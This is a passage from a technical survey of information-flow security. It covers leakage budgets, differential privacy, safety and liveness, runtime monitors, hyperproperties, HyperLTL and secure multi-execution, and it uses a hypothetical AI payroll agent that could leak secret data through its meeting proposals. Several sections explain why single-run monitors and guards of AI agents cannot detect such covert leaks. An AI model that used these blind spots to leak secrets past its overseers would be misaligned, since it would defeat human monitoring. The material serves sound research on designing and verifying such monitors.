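Adding up leakage for one particular set of beliefs is not safe, because steps that each leak nothing by this measure can leak something together. Suppose the observer thinks that the secret bit is 1 with probability 90%. After one report, 1 is still at least as good a guess as 0, whether the report is 0 or 1. The chance of being right remains 90%, so the leakage is zero. After two reports, however, the observer should guess 0 if both are 0. This raises the chance of being right to 97.2%, a leakage of about 0.11 bits.

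The requirement that random choices be independent also matters. Suppose a program publishes a random bit r, then a second bit that is 0 if r equals the secret bit and 1 if it doesn't. Each published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so each leaks nothing by itself, even in the worst case. But anyone who sees both can work out the secret. A budget that counted each release separately would record no leakage for the pair.

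In many sequences, later steps use the results of earlier ones, as when the lender chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) gives bounds for this adaptive composition and for repeated independent runs.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses a similar budget for data about people. A program adds random noise to its results, and a number ε, the privacy loss, limits how much any one person's data can affect them. For any two files that differ only in one person's data, and any set R of possible results,

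P(result in R, given file 1) ≤ e^ε · P(result in R, given file 2)

If ε is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

Suppose a program makes two releases with fresh noise, and their privacy losses are ε1 and ε2. The probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second once the first is known. One person's data can change these by factors of at most e^ε1 and e^ε2, so it can change their product by a factor of at most

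e^ε1 · e^ε2 = e^(ε1 + ε2)

The privacy losses therefore add up. After 20 releases at 0.1 each, the total loss is at most 2.0, and one person's data can change the probability of the whole series by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4. The bound also holds if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as long as each release stays within its limit whatever those answers were.

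The payroll office could use this method for the wage totals it sends to the accountant each month. Exact totals have infinite privacy loss, because one employee's departure can turn a certain result into an impossible one. If the office added suitable noise, each total could have a loss of 0.1, and the office could decide in advance how many to send. The accountant would have to accept less accurate figures.

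### What a budget must know

A budget works only if it counts every release about the same secret. If the count restarts with each run, the lender can ask one question per run and learn the whole salary. Separate budgets for separate recipients fail in the same way if the recipients cooperate. Two lenders who are each allowed seven questions can combine their answers and identify the salary.

The leakage counted for each release must also include what it reveals to an observer who has seen all the earlier ones, as the example of the two random bits shows. In zero-knowledge proofs, auxiliary input accounts for this earlier information. A guard that checks only the text of the second message can't detect that an earlier message contained the bit needed to decode it. The guard needs information about how the program produced both messages, or else it must count the most that the second could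 reveal.

Silence counts as a release if it depends on the secret, as it did in the counting program, and so does a refusal. If a guard checks the true answer before deciding whether to refuse a question, the refusal can reveal that answer.

Finally, whoever sets the limit has to know how much can leak before the secret becomes easy to guess. Ten bits of leakage leave a random 128-bit key practically impossible to guess, but reduce 10,000 possible salaries to about ten. The safe limit also depends on what the observer already knows. A lender who has seen a job advertisement may already know that the salary is one of 500 values, and would then need only nine questions to find it instead of fourteen.

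*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes a system that takes such knowledge into account. It models the asker's beliefs about the secret as a probability distribution, estimates how an answer would change them, and uses that estimate to decide whether to reply. However, the model has to match what the person really knows, and the company may never have heard of the advertisement. With a budget based on min-capacity, the company can calculate how much each answer uses without such a model, because one bit at most doubles the chance of a correct guess, whatever the observer knew before. But the company still has to estimate the initial chance to decide how many doublings it can allow.

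## 2000–2010: what a monitor of one run can enforce, and what it cannot

Some guards keep a history of the current run, such as a count of releases or a list of the files a program has opened. Between 2000 and 2010, researchers built on a 1985 classification of requirements to work out which policies such a guard can enforce and why it cannot enforce secrecy.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Later authors call this a "trace property" to distinguish it from properties of whole systems.

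A safety property forbids something bad, such as an email to an address outside the approved list. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Writing σ[..i] for the first i states of σ, the condition is

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a reply to each of the clerk's requests. Formally, L is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation in L:

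for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ L

A finite run therefore cannot violate a liveness property. Even if the clerk has waited a week for a reply, one may still come tomorrow. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. "Every request gets a reply within fifty actions" is violated once fifty actions have passed without a reply, whatever happens afterward.

Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include two processes never using a shared resource at once and a server handling requests in the order they arrive. Their examples of liveness include a program eventually finishing and a process never getting permanently stuck.

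Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, a payroll agent might be required never to close the month's accounts before sending the summary, which is a safety property, and to eventually send the summary, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To see why, take any property P. Let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be extended to runs in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

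It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If no continuation is in P, none is in S either, because every finite beginning of a run in S can be continued to a run in P. Every continuation of α is then outside S, and so in L.

Distinguishing safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. Developers can prove safety by induction, showing that every step preserves an invariant, as Bell and LaPadula did. They typically prove liveness by showing that some quantity keeps decreasing until the desired event happens.

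### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate it if the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and many operating-system protections work this way. These mechanisms have information only about the steps that have happened. Compilers and theorem provers are not in this class, because they analyze a program's text for information about all its possible runs.

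Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties:

1. The monitor judges each run by itself, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails alone.
2. The monitor can't rely on future steps. If a finite run is unacceptable, the monitor must reject it even if a later step would have put it right, because the program might stop before taking that step.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable finite beginning.

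A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

In Schneider's main example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. For the payroll file, the monitor is an automaton with two states, "not read" and "read", and it starts in "not read".

| Monitor's state | Agent opens the payroll file | Agent sends an email | Agent does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| not read | allow, and change to "read" | allow | allow |
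| read | allow | halt the agent | allow |

The monitor needs exactly one bit of memory. Suppose the agent sends the same email in two runs, but opened the payroll file first in only one of them. A check based only on the email must treat both runs alike. Allowing the email breaks the rule in the run where the payroll file was opened, and blocking it stops a permitted message in the other. The marker "payroll file opened", described earlier, solves this by storing the automaton's state where a per-action check can read it.

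Other rules need more memory. A daily limit on payments to each recipient requires a separate total for each one. Schneider's automata can have infinitely many states, because some safety properties depend on an ever-growing history. But Schneider thought the security policies of real systems need only modest storage.

Recognizing the relevant actions is often harder. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the monitor must recognize them all. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for AI agents, gives the example of a network call inside a Python script. A guard that checks only the "run script" action would miss the call, so Tether applies its rules to the observed side effects of an agent's actions. Developers write Tether policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can prove that a policy prevents network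 access after the agent reads a sensitive file.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property, even if it observes the run perfectly. For example, a rule that no user may wait more than sixty seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, because any violation shows up in a finite run. But the monitor can't prevent a violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were sixty program steps instead, halting would work, because the program would take no more steps.

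A monitor also cannot make a program do something by halting it. Schneider describes a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can block every other action, but a seller who stops has not broken the rule. A guarantee that the customer gets the service would be a liveness property.

Halting monitors do compose. If several watch the same program, a run continues only while all of them accept it, so together they enforce all of their policies. A company can therefore split a complicated policy into simple rules and have a different part of the system enforce each one. But the combined policy is still a safety property, so adding more halting monitors can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

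### Monitors that can edit a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), asked what more a monitor can enforce if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. They required that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor leave unchanged any run that already obeys it. By this standard, a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check on finite runs and that a program satisfies by doing nothing.

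A monitor that can edit a run can enforce more properties than one that can only halt it. Suppose every batch of payments must end with an audit entry. An unfinished batch breaks the rule, but the agent can fix this by writing the entry, so the rule isn't a safety property. A halting monitor that allowed the first payment couldn't guarantee that the entry would follow. An editing monitor can hold the payments in a queue while the agent continues as if they had gone through, then release the whole batch when the agent writes the entry.

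The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. This class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually write an audit entry if it does anything.

The monitor still cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose the agent must eventually close every file it opens. It might open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. This run obeys the rule because the agent eventually closes each file. But some file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding.

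Queuing also fails when an action has to take effect before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. The monitor can't check what the program does with the reply before releasing the email.

AI agents often work this way. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proved that a guard can enforce only safety properties if it must decide on each action before the action takes irreversible effect and may not interfere with runs that obey the policy. This holds even if the guard can replace one action with another. For example, such a guard can't enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed.

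Ray's result also assumes that the guard can correctly test whatever the policy mentions. This is realistic for a spending limit but less so for a rule against emailing personal data, because a classifier has to judge whether a text contains such data and will sometimes be wrong.

Letting the monitor edit emails doesn't solve the problem of the agent that proposes Thursday when the payroll file lists redundancies and Tuesday otherwise. The monitor could replace every proposal with the same fixed text, but it would also alter the emails of an agent that leaked nothing.

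### Why noninterference is not a trace property

McLean gave a short proof in 1994 that secrecy can't be a requirement on individual runs. The proof uses the requirement that every possible low behaviour be compatible with every possible high behaviour. If this were a trace property, there would be a set P of acceptable runs, and a system would be secure exactly when all its runs were in P.

1. Take the system that can produce every trace. It is secure, because every combination of high and low behaviour is possible. All its runs must therefore be in P, so P contains every trace.
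2. Now keep only the traces in which each high input appears as a low output one step later. This smaller system publishes every secret it receives, so it isn't secure.
3. Since P contains every trace, it contains all the runs of the smaller system. That system would therefore count as secure, which is a contradiction.

McLean credits Jim Gray with first pointing out, by a different argument, that these properties are not trace properties.

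The coin-tossing agent and the leaking agent illustrate the proof in a small case, since every run of the leaking agent is also a run of the coin-tossing agent, which is secure.

A similar argument works without randomness, so it also applies to the original 1982 definition. An agent that always proposes Thursday and one that always proposes Tuesday are both secure, so all their runs would have to be acceptable. But each of the leaking agent's two runs is also a run of one of these agents, so the leaking agent would count as secure.

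Integrity and availability can raise the same difficulty as secrecy. McLean describes a system that takes a set of numbers and returns them in some order. Confidentiality may require that high inputs not affect the order a low user sees, and integrity may require that low inputs not affect the order a high user sees. Availability may require that low users not delay high users. Each requirement depends on what could have happened in other runs, so none is a trace property.

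A trace property can sometimes be a good substitute for a property of the whole set of runs. The average response time over all possible runs isn't a property of any single run, but the average over one long run can approximate it. McLean doubted that secrecy has an equally simple substitute. One candidate would call a run secure if its low events don't help anyone work out its high inputs. McLean objected that making this precise would require much more complicated mathematics.

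Schneider's result implies that no single-run monitor can enforce noninterference exactly. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter policy. The two-state automaton, for example, also blocks harmless emails.

Pandey and colleagues proved a sharper version for AI agents. Their policy requires an agent to disclose the same thing in any two runs with the same public inputs and the same permitted information. An agent with only one possible run always obeys this policy, because a run can't differ from itself. If a monitor raises an alarm about some run, that alarm would be false for an agent that could produce only that run. A single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't raise any alarm, so it detects no violations of this policy.

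The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable language model inside the monitor would not help. But it assumes that the monitor must work for any agent and has no information about the agent except the run. Someone who can examine the agent's design may know more, for example that the part that writes the email can't access the payroll file.

### How removing behaviours can create a leak

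Developers often start from a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them later. The finished program then has only some of the runs that the specification allowed. This process, called refinement, can't break a trace property, because if every run in the specification is acceptable, so is every run that remains.

McLean's proof shows that refinement can break noninterference, because a system that allows every behavior is secure, and the system that publishes every secret is a refinement of it. In Clarkson and Schneider's smaller example, a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but an implementation that always outputs the secret bit also satisfies the specification. Morgan calls this problem the "Refinement Paradox".

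McLean treats the fact that refinement can break a security requirement as a separate lesson from the proof that noninterference is not a trace property. The standard theory of trace properties, including Abadi and Lamport's results on composition, doesn't apply to requirements that aren't trace properties. If refinement can break a requirement, a program that correctly implements a secure specification may still leak. Some requirements aren't trace properties, yet refinement can't break them.

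Guards remove behaviours too, so a guard can create a leak. Suppose the company requires the personnel director to attend any meeting about redundancies. The director is away on Tuesdays, so a guard blocks the coin-tossing agent from proposing Tuesday if the payroll file lists redundancies. The agent leaked nothing without the guard. With it, the accountant can infer from a proposal for Tuesday that there are no redundancies, even though every decision the guard makes is correct.

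A guard that blocks more than necessary may be a nuisance, but it can't cause a violation of a safety property. Refinement can break properties such as GNI, so developers need restricted forms of it. Mantel (2001) proposed several that preserve information-flow properties.

### Hyperproperties

McLean concluded that possibilistic security properties are sets of sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) developed this idea into a general theory and called a set of sets of traces a hyperproperty. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is the set of all systems that a policy allows. A system T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

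Suppose only four runs are conceivable, one for each combination of two payroll files and two days. A trace property is any set of these runs, so there are 2^4 = 16 trace properties. A hyperproperty is any set of those sets, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 hyperproperties. Each trace property P corresponds to one hyperproperty, which contains every system whose runs are all in P. The other 65,520 hyperproperties cannot be expressed as a test of individual runs.

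#### Safety hyperproperties and k-safety

Clarkson and Schneider extended safety and liveness to hyperproperties by replacing a finite run with a finite set of finite runs. Let M be such a set, and write M ≤ T if every run in M is the beginning of some run of T. Then H is a safety hyperproperty if

T ∉ H ⇒ there is an M ≤ T such that T′ ∉ H for every T′ with M ≤ T′

M is like the notes of a tester who watches a system, restarts it as often as necessary and records each partial run. The tester can record any violation of a safety hyperproperty in such notes, and it remains a violation whatever the system's other runs are.

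A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k runs. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties, and properties that compare two runs are typically 2-safety.

Larger values of k also occur. Suppose a system splits a password into five shares, and an attacker needs all five to reconstruct it. The system must not release all five, even over many runs. If each run releases one share, showing a violation takes five runs. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a rule that covers every possible number of shares. This rule is a safety hyperproperty, but no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation.

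A guard that keeps its records between runs can prevent the release of the fifth share, because all five runs actually happen. Those records may not be enough for the payroll agent, because checking it requires a comparison with a run on another payroll file, which may never happen.

Observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty that protects secrets. It requires that if two runs start from states that look the same to the low observer, the runs also look the same to it. Two runs are enough to show that the leaking agent violates this property, one in which the agent proposes Thursday and another in which it proposes Tuesday.

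The coin-tossing agent also violates observational determinism, although it leaks nothing. Two runs are enough to show a violation because any difference between the two emails counts as one, even if chance caused it. The policy therefore rules out harmless randomness as well as leaks. The version that Clarkson and Schneider discuss also permits leaks through silence, as does the progress-insensitive condition described earlier.

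In 2008, Clarkson and Schneider classified the original noninterference as a safety hyperproperty, because a run and its purged counterpart can show a violation. They later corrected this, because two runs are enough only if the tester already knows that the system is deterministic. Otherwise, a difference between the runs might be due to chance.

#### Liveness hyperproperties

Generalized noninterference (GNI) requires that for any two runs of a system, there be a third with the high inputs of one and the low events of the other. A system violates GNI when such a third run is impossible, but a tester can observe only that it hasn't happened yet.

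GNI is therefore a liveness hyperproperty, meaning that any finite set of observations is compatible with it:

for every M there is a T′ with M ≤ T′ and T′ ∈ H

For GNI, T′ can always be McLean's system of all traces. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the other possibilistic information-flow policies are liveness hyperproperties too.

Suppose a tester runs the leaking agent two hundred times, and it always chooses Thursday when the file contains redundancies and Tuesday when it doesn't. GNI could still hold, because the next run might be different. The runs are strong statistical evidence that the choice depends on the file, but GNI ignores probabilities. To prove a violation, the tester has to know what the agent cannot do, perhaps from reading its code. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) shows that for some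 properties of this type, a monitor can construct the extra run it needs from a rule supplied in advance.

#### Refinement and decomposition

These definitions imply that refining a system preserves any security policy that is a safety hyperproperty. Suppose a developer removes some runs from a system T, leaving a smaller system S. If S violates a safety hyperproperty, some finite set M of partial runs shows it. Every partial run in M is the beginning of a run of S, and therefore of a run of T, so T violates the hyperproperty too.

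The argument fails for GNI because no such M exists. A system may satisfy GNI only because it contains the third run for some pair. If the developer removes that run and keeps the pair, the system no longer satisfies GNI.

Clarkson and Schneider also proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. The construction from 1985 still works when systems replace runs and finite sets of partial runs replace finite beginnings.

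For example, one version of noninterference also forbids secrets from affecting whether a program finishes. Its safety part requires that any two finished runs that looked the same at the start also look the same at the end. Its liveness part requires that two runs that look the same at the start either both finish or both run forever. The earlier program that loops forever if the payroll file lists redundancies violates the liveness part. However long a tester waits, they can't tell an endless loop from a slow check, so watching two runs for a finite time can't prove the leak.

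Finite tests can detect violations of the safety part of the decomposition. For k-safety, testers can apply ordinary safety methods to k copies of the system running side by side. A violation of the liveness part alone never shows in a finite set of partial runs, so finding it requires other knowledge of the system.

### How much a checker must see

Pandey and colleagues applied this classification to the policies of AI agents and found that four kinds of rule can be safety properties of a single run: keeping to the user's task, restricting where outputs come from, staying within the user's consent, and renewing delegated authority. A rule that disclosures may depend only on information relevant to the agent's declared purpose is a 2-safety hyperproperty.

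The table classifies six policies for the payroll agent. The last column gives the minimum a checker must observe to establish a violation if it has no information about how the agent works.

| Policy | Type | The least a checker must see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails only addresses that the current permissions table allows. | safety | one action, with the current state |
| The agent sends no email after opening the payroll file. | safety | one run, with memory |
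| Every request from the clerk eventually gets a reply. | liveness | one run, with memory, followed without end |
| The same request and the same total wages always lead to the same email. | 2-safety | two runs |
| Anything the accountant can see is compatible with every payroll file (GNI). | liveness hyperproperty | the whole set of runs |
| The average response time over all possible runs is below one second. | liveness hyperproperty | the whole set of runs |

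The boundary between the first two rows depends on what the state records, as with the marker for the payroll file.

Two runs can be enough to show that the agent violates the fourth policy, but showing that it complies requires a comparison of every pair of runs or a proof about the agent's design.

No finite run can show whether the agent follows the policy on replies. If a request is unanswered when the checker stops watching, the agent might have replied later, and even if the agent has answered every request so far, the clerk may make another that never gets a reply. If the company set a deadline of fifty actions, a monitor with a counter could detect every late reply, but halting the agent would not produce the reply.

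The policy on average response time is similar, because enough fast runs could make up for any number of slow ones. The company could instead limit the response time in every run. This limit is a safety property, so a single run can show a violation, but it rules out agents that are fast enough on average if they are occasionally slow.

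## 2004–2025: comparing runs, and cheaper substitutes

Most tools for checking programs look for a single run that goes wrong, so they can't directly test noninterference, which compares two runs. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) shows how to use these tools by turning two runs of a program into one run of a longer program, a method called self-composition.

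### Self-composition

This four-line program chooses a day for the payroll office's meeting with the accountant:

    day := "Tuesday"
    if redundancies then
        day := "Thursday"
    send day

The variable `redundancies` is high, and `day` is low. No line copies the secret into `day`, but the secret determines whether the third line runs, so the accountant can work out the secret from the day. This is an implicit flow, whereas in an explicit flow, such as `l := h + 1`, the program computes a low value directly from a high one.

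To self-compose the program, we write it out twice, rename the variables in each copy, and replace the email with a check that the two days agree:

    day1 := "Tuesday"
    if redundancies1 then day1 := "Thursday"
    day2 := "Tuesday"
    if redundancies2 then day2 := "Thursday"
    check that day1 = day2

If the program had low inputs, both copies would start with the same ones. Their secrets may differ. The copies share no variables, so one run of the long program contains two independent runs of the short one.

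| redundancies1 | redundancies2 | day1 | day2 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | Tuesday | Tuesday | passes |
| no | yes | Tuesday | Thursday | fails |
| yes | no | Thursday | Tuesday | fails |
| yes | yes | Thursday | Thursday | passes |

"The check never fails" is an ordinary safety property of the long program. A tool that finds a failure also finds the two payroll files that cause it.

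The method is exact for deterministic programs that always finish, so the check can fail only if the program leaks. Suppose we change the first line so that day starts as "Thursday". The program sends the same day whatever the file contains, and the check always passes. Many type systems, which check a program's text against fixed rules, would still reject it because it assigns to a low variable after testing a high one. Barthe and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of false alarm.

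Their method can also allow for declassification by comparing only runs that release the same permitted information. In their example, a program announces whether an entered code matches a secret PIN. The proof assumes that both copies of the program receive the same code and get the same result from the comparison.

Basic self-composition misses leaks through termination, because if the first copy loops forever, the run never reaches the check. A tool must also work out what the first copy computed before it can compare the two copies' results, which is hard if the program contains complicated loops. Running the copies in step often helps, because the tool may then only need to show that their low variables stay equal.

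If a program is nondeterministic, the second copy must have some way to produce each result of the first. A check on individual runs of the long program can't express this, so Barthe and colleagues used a branching-time logic, which can describe the different ways a run might continue. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extended self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, using tools that already check high-level designs of industrial systems.

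### HyperLTL

A developer may prefer to state the comparison between runs and leave the method of checking it to a tool. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, introduced HyperLTL, a language for this purpose. It extends linear temporal logic, which describes a single run with operators such as G, meaning "at every step". HyperLTL adds names for runs, so one formula can refer to several of them.

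For a deterministic system with a low input l at the start and a low output o, noninterference is

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

In words, for every run π and every run π′, if the low input is the same in both, then at every step the low output is the same in both. The formula doesn't mention the high input, so the two runs may have any secrets.

Applied to a system that makes random choices, the same formula expresses observational determinism, which the coin-tossing agent fails. With h for the high input and π″ for the third run that it requires, generalized noninterference (GNI) is

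∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″))

Some older logics also have the phrase "for every run", but using it twice doesn't compare two runs. In CTL*, the second use replaces the run under discussion, and the rest of the formula can no longer refer to the original one.

HyperLTL can also express a limit on leakage. If a deterministic program's secret is equally likely to take any of its possible values, the program leaks more than n bits, by the measure based on a single guess, exactly when there are 2^n + 1 runs with the same low input but all different low outputs. Showing that a program exceeds its limit therefore takes three runs if the limit is one bit and 1,025 if it is ten.

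### The cost of checking every run

A model checker decides whether all the runs of a finite model satisfy a formula. The memory it needs depends heavily on how often the formula switches between "for every run" and "there is a run". According to Finkbeiner, a formula that uses only "for every run" needs memory proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. GNI switches once, and checking it can take memory polynomial in the number of states. Each further switch adds an exponential to the memory needed.

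Even the case that takes the least computation can be impractical to check, because the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. A program with 30 bits of memory can have about a billion states, and two copies of it can have about 10¹⁸ pairs of states. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype checked models of up to 10 states in about ten seconds but couldn't handle models of 1,000 states.

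Later tools do better by avoiding the general method. MCHyper, for instance, joins copies of a circuit and gives the result to an ordinary hardware checker. For properties like GNI, a tool can treat the check as a game in which one player builds the two given runs step by step while the other builds the third. If the second player can always extend the third run as the property requires, the system has the property.

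The reverse doesn't hold, because the second player may lose even in a secure system when each move depends on how the other runs will continue. Developers can fix this by adding variables that supply information about the future. Finkbeiner reports that researchers have extended the game method to software with infinitely many states. But a developer still needs a precise description of what the program can do at each step, which for the payroll agent would have to include how the language model chooses its words.

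### Comparing runs as they happen

A monitor can instead compare runs that actually take place. In the parallel version, it follows a fixed number of runs side by side. Devriese and Piessens describe one such system, TightLip for Linux, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. When a program opens a confidential file, TightLip starts a second copy of the program, which gets the file with the confidential data removed. It then compares the requests that the two copies make to the operating system. As long as the requests match, the original continues normally. After the first difference, the comparison is no longer meaningful, so TightLip has to treat everything the original sends as sensitive or take a cruder measure, such as killing it.

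In the sequential version, runs arrive one after another and the monitor compares each with those before it. The basic algorithm stores every earlier run and follows every combination that the policy mentions. With 1,000 runs, a policy that compares two has

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs to consider, and the next run adds another 1,000. A policy that compares three runs has more than 166 million combinations.

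Some policies don't need all these comparisons. If runs with the same low input must have the same low output, the monitor can keep one run for each low input and compare new runs with that one. Finkbeiner describes tools that recognize such policies and store the shared beginnings of runs only once.

A monitor of this kind can still enforce the wrong property. Suppose it blocks any email that differs from an earlier reply to the same request. If the leaking agent proposes Thursday in the first month, the monitor lets only Thursday through from then on. All the emails that leave the company agree, but the accountant has already learned from the first email that the first payroll file listed redundancies. With a different first file, the agent would have proposed Tuesday, but the monitor has no record of that run because it never happened.

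### What randomness changes

When a program behaves at random, two different outputs may mean nothing. The requirement is instead that every low output be equally likely whichever secret the program has. For two payroll files, this means

P(output | file 1) = P(output | file 2)

for every possible output. No fixed number of runs can settle whether this equation holds. An agent that proposes Thursday half the time with either file can produce any series of days. So can an agent whose chance of proposing Thursday rises by a tiny amount when the file lists redundancies. However many runs a tester makes, some difference is too small to show up reliably.

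A tester can look for a difference of a given size, ε. Suppose the agent proposes Thursday with probability 1/2 for one file and 1/2 + ε for the other, and the tester runs it n times on each. The two shares of Thursdays will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2n). To make the real difference three times as large as this, the tester needs

n = 9/(2ε²)

| Difference in probability | Runs needed on each file |
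|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 450 |
| 1 percentage point | 45,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,500,000 |

A test that required less certainty would need fewer runs, but the number would still grow as 1/ε². The tester needs fewer runs if the agent never proposes Thursday for one of the files. A single Thursday proposal for the other file then proves the difference, and the tester can expect one after about 1/ε runs on that file.

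The accountant faces the same limit and, with only twelve emails a year, has no realistic chance of noticing a difference of one percentage point. An outsider who can send the agent thousands of requests about the same file has a much better chance. The figures also cover only one feature of the email and one pair of files. A leak might instead affect the greeting or the length of a sentence, and might occur only with files that nobody tried.

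A tester who controls the program's random numbers can sometimes avoid sampling. If two copies with different files receive the same random numbers and send the same email for every possible sequence of them, the two distributions of emails must be equal. This test can raise false alarms. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose the day but swaps the days when the file lists redundancies. Each day is still equally likely with either file, but two copies given the same toss and different files always choose different days.

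Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities out of HyperLTL, though later logics include them. Ando and Guttman, in *Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences*, measure a leak by how much an observation should change the probabilities the observer assigns to someone else's behaviour. Their composition theorems resemble a basic result of information theory, that processing a message further can't make it reveal more about its source if the later steps have no access to the secret themselves.

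### Labels

Comparing runs takes a lot of work, so developers often enforce a stricter rule that doesn't require it. With information-flow labels, a tracker marks every value as high or low, gives each computed value the highest label among its inputs, and stops high values from reaching low outputs. In l := h + 1, the sum is high because h is high, so the tracker catches the explicit flow to l.

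A tracker that follows only data misses the implicit flow in the four-line program. "Thursday" is a constant in the program's text, so it is low, and day holds a low value whichever way the test goes. *Information-flow Security*, a set of lecture slides from Portland State University, gives a smaller example, in which l starts as false and becomes true if h is true. At the end l equals h, although the program never copies h.

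The usual repair is to mark as high every value that the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program can still leak the secret if the tracker analyzes only the branch that runs. When the payroll file lists redundancies, the third line makes day high and the tracker blocks the email. Otherwise the program skips that line, day keeps its low label, and the proposal for Tuesday goes out. An accountant who receives it learns that there are no redundancies.

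A static analysis avoids this problem by reading the whole program in advance. It marks `day` as high after the test whether or not the third line runs, so it rejects the program. Another approach, No Sensitive Upgrade, stops a program when it tries to change a low variable inside a secret branch. The accountant then receives either Tuesday or nothing, so whether a message arrives still reveals the secret. In *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, Algehed and Flanagan (2020) therefore classify this approach as secure only under a definition that ignores runs that don't finish.

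Labels can also leak information. In an example from Algehed and Flanagan, a program counts the items it receives and gives the count the highest label among them. The count is public unless at least one item is confidential, so whether the public receives a count reveals whether there were any confidential items.

Sound labelling implies noninterference. If an analysis has fixed sound labels in advance, then any two runs with the same low inputs always agree on their low variables.

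1. If a step outside any secret branch changes a low variable, it uses only low values. These are the same in both runs, so the result is the same too.
2. If a secret sends the runs into different branches, those branches change only high variables, so the low variables still agree when the runs meet again.

Low outputs contain only low values, so they also match. This is the same induction as in the unwinding theorem, with two states looking the same when their low variables have equal values. A tool can then accept a program without comparing its runs, because the labelling rules have already been proved safe for any two runs.

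The proof assumes that the program is deterministic and that the rules cover every operation and every output. The guarantee doesn't cover termination or timing unless the rules do.

Labels cause false alarms because they record that a secret might have affected a value, so the rules reject the version of the program that always sends Thursday. Algehed and Flanagan call the number of false alarms on real programs "unmanageable", even with the best tools. Labels on an agent's data are even coarser if everything the language model writes takes the highest label in its context.

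### Secure multi-execution

Instead of checking whether a program leaks, a company can run it in a way that prevents leaks. Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens proposed in 2010, runs a separate copy of the program for each security level. With two levels, the rules are:

- The low copy receives the low inputs, and a default value in place of each high input. Only this copy may produce low outputs.
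- The high copy receives all the real inputs. Only this copy may produce high outputs.

In the payroll office, the low copy would receive the clerk's request and an empty payroll file, then write the email to the accountant. The high copy would receive the real file and write the confidential summary. It would also try to send an email, which the system would discard.

Noninterference follows almost immediately, because the low copy never receives a secret and so its outputs can't depend on one. This holds even if the program is malicious or nobody has read its code. The guarantee also covers termination and timing if the low copy never has to wait for the high one. Devriese and Piessens proved this for a simple deterministic language when the low copy runs first.

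The proof depends on high outputs not influencing later low inputs. If the clerk reads the confidential summary and then words a public request differently because of it, the secret reaches the low copy through the clerk.

Programs that were already secure behave as before. If a program is noninterfering, replacing its secrets with defaults doesn't change its low outputs, so the low copy's outputs are correct. The high copy receives all the real inputs, so its outputs are correct too. Devriese and Piessens proved this for runs that finish, using a definition of noninterference that also forbids secrets from affecting whether the program finishes.

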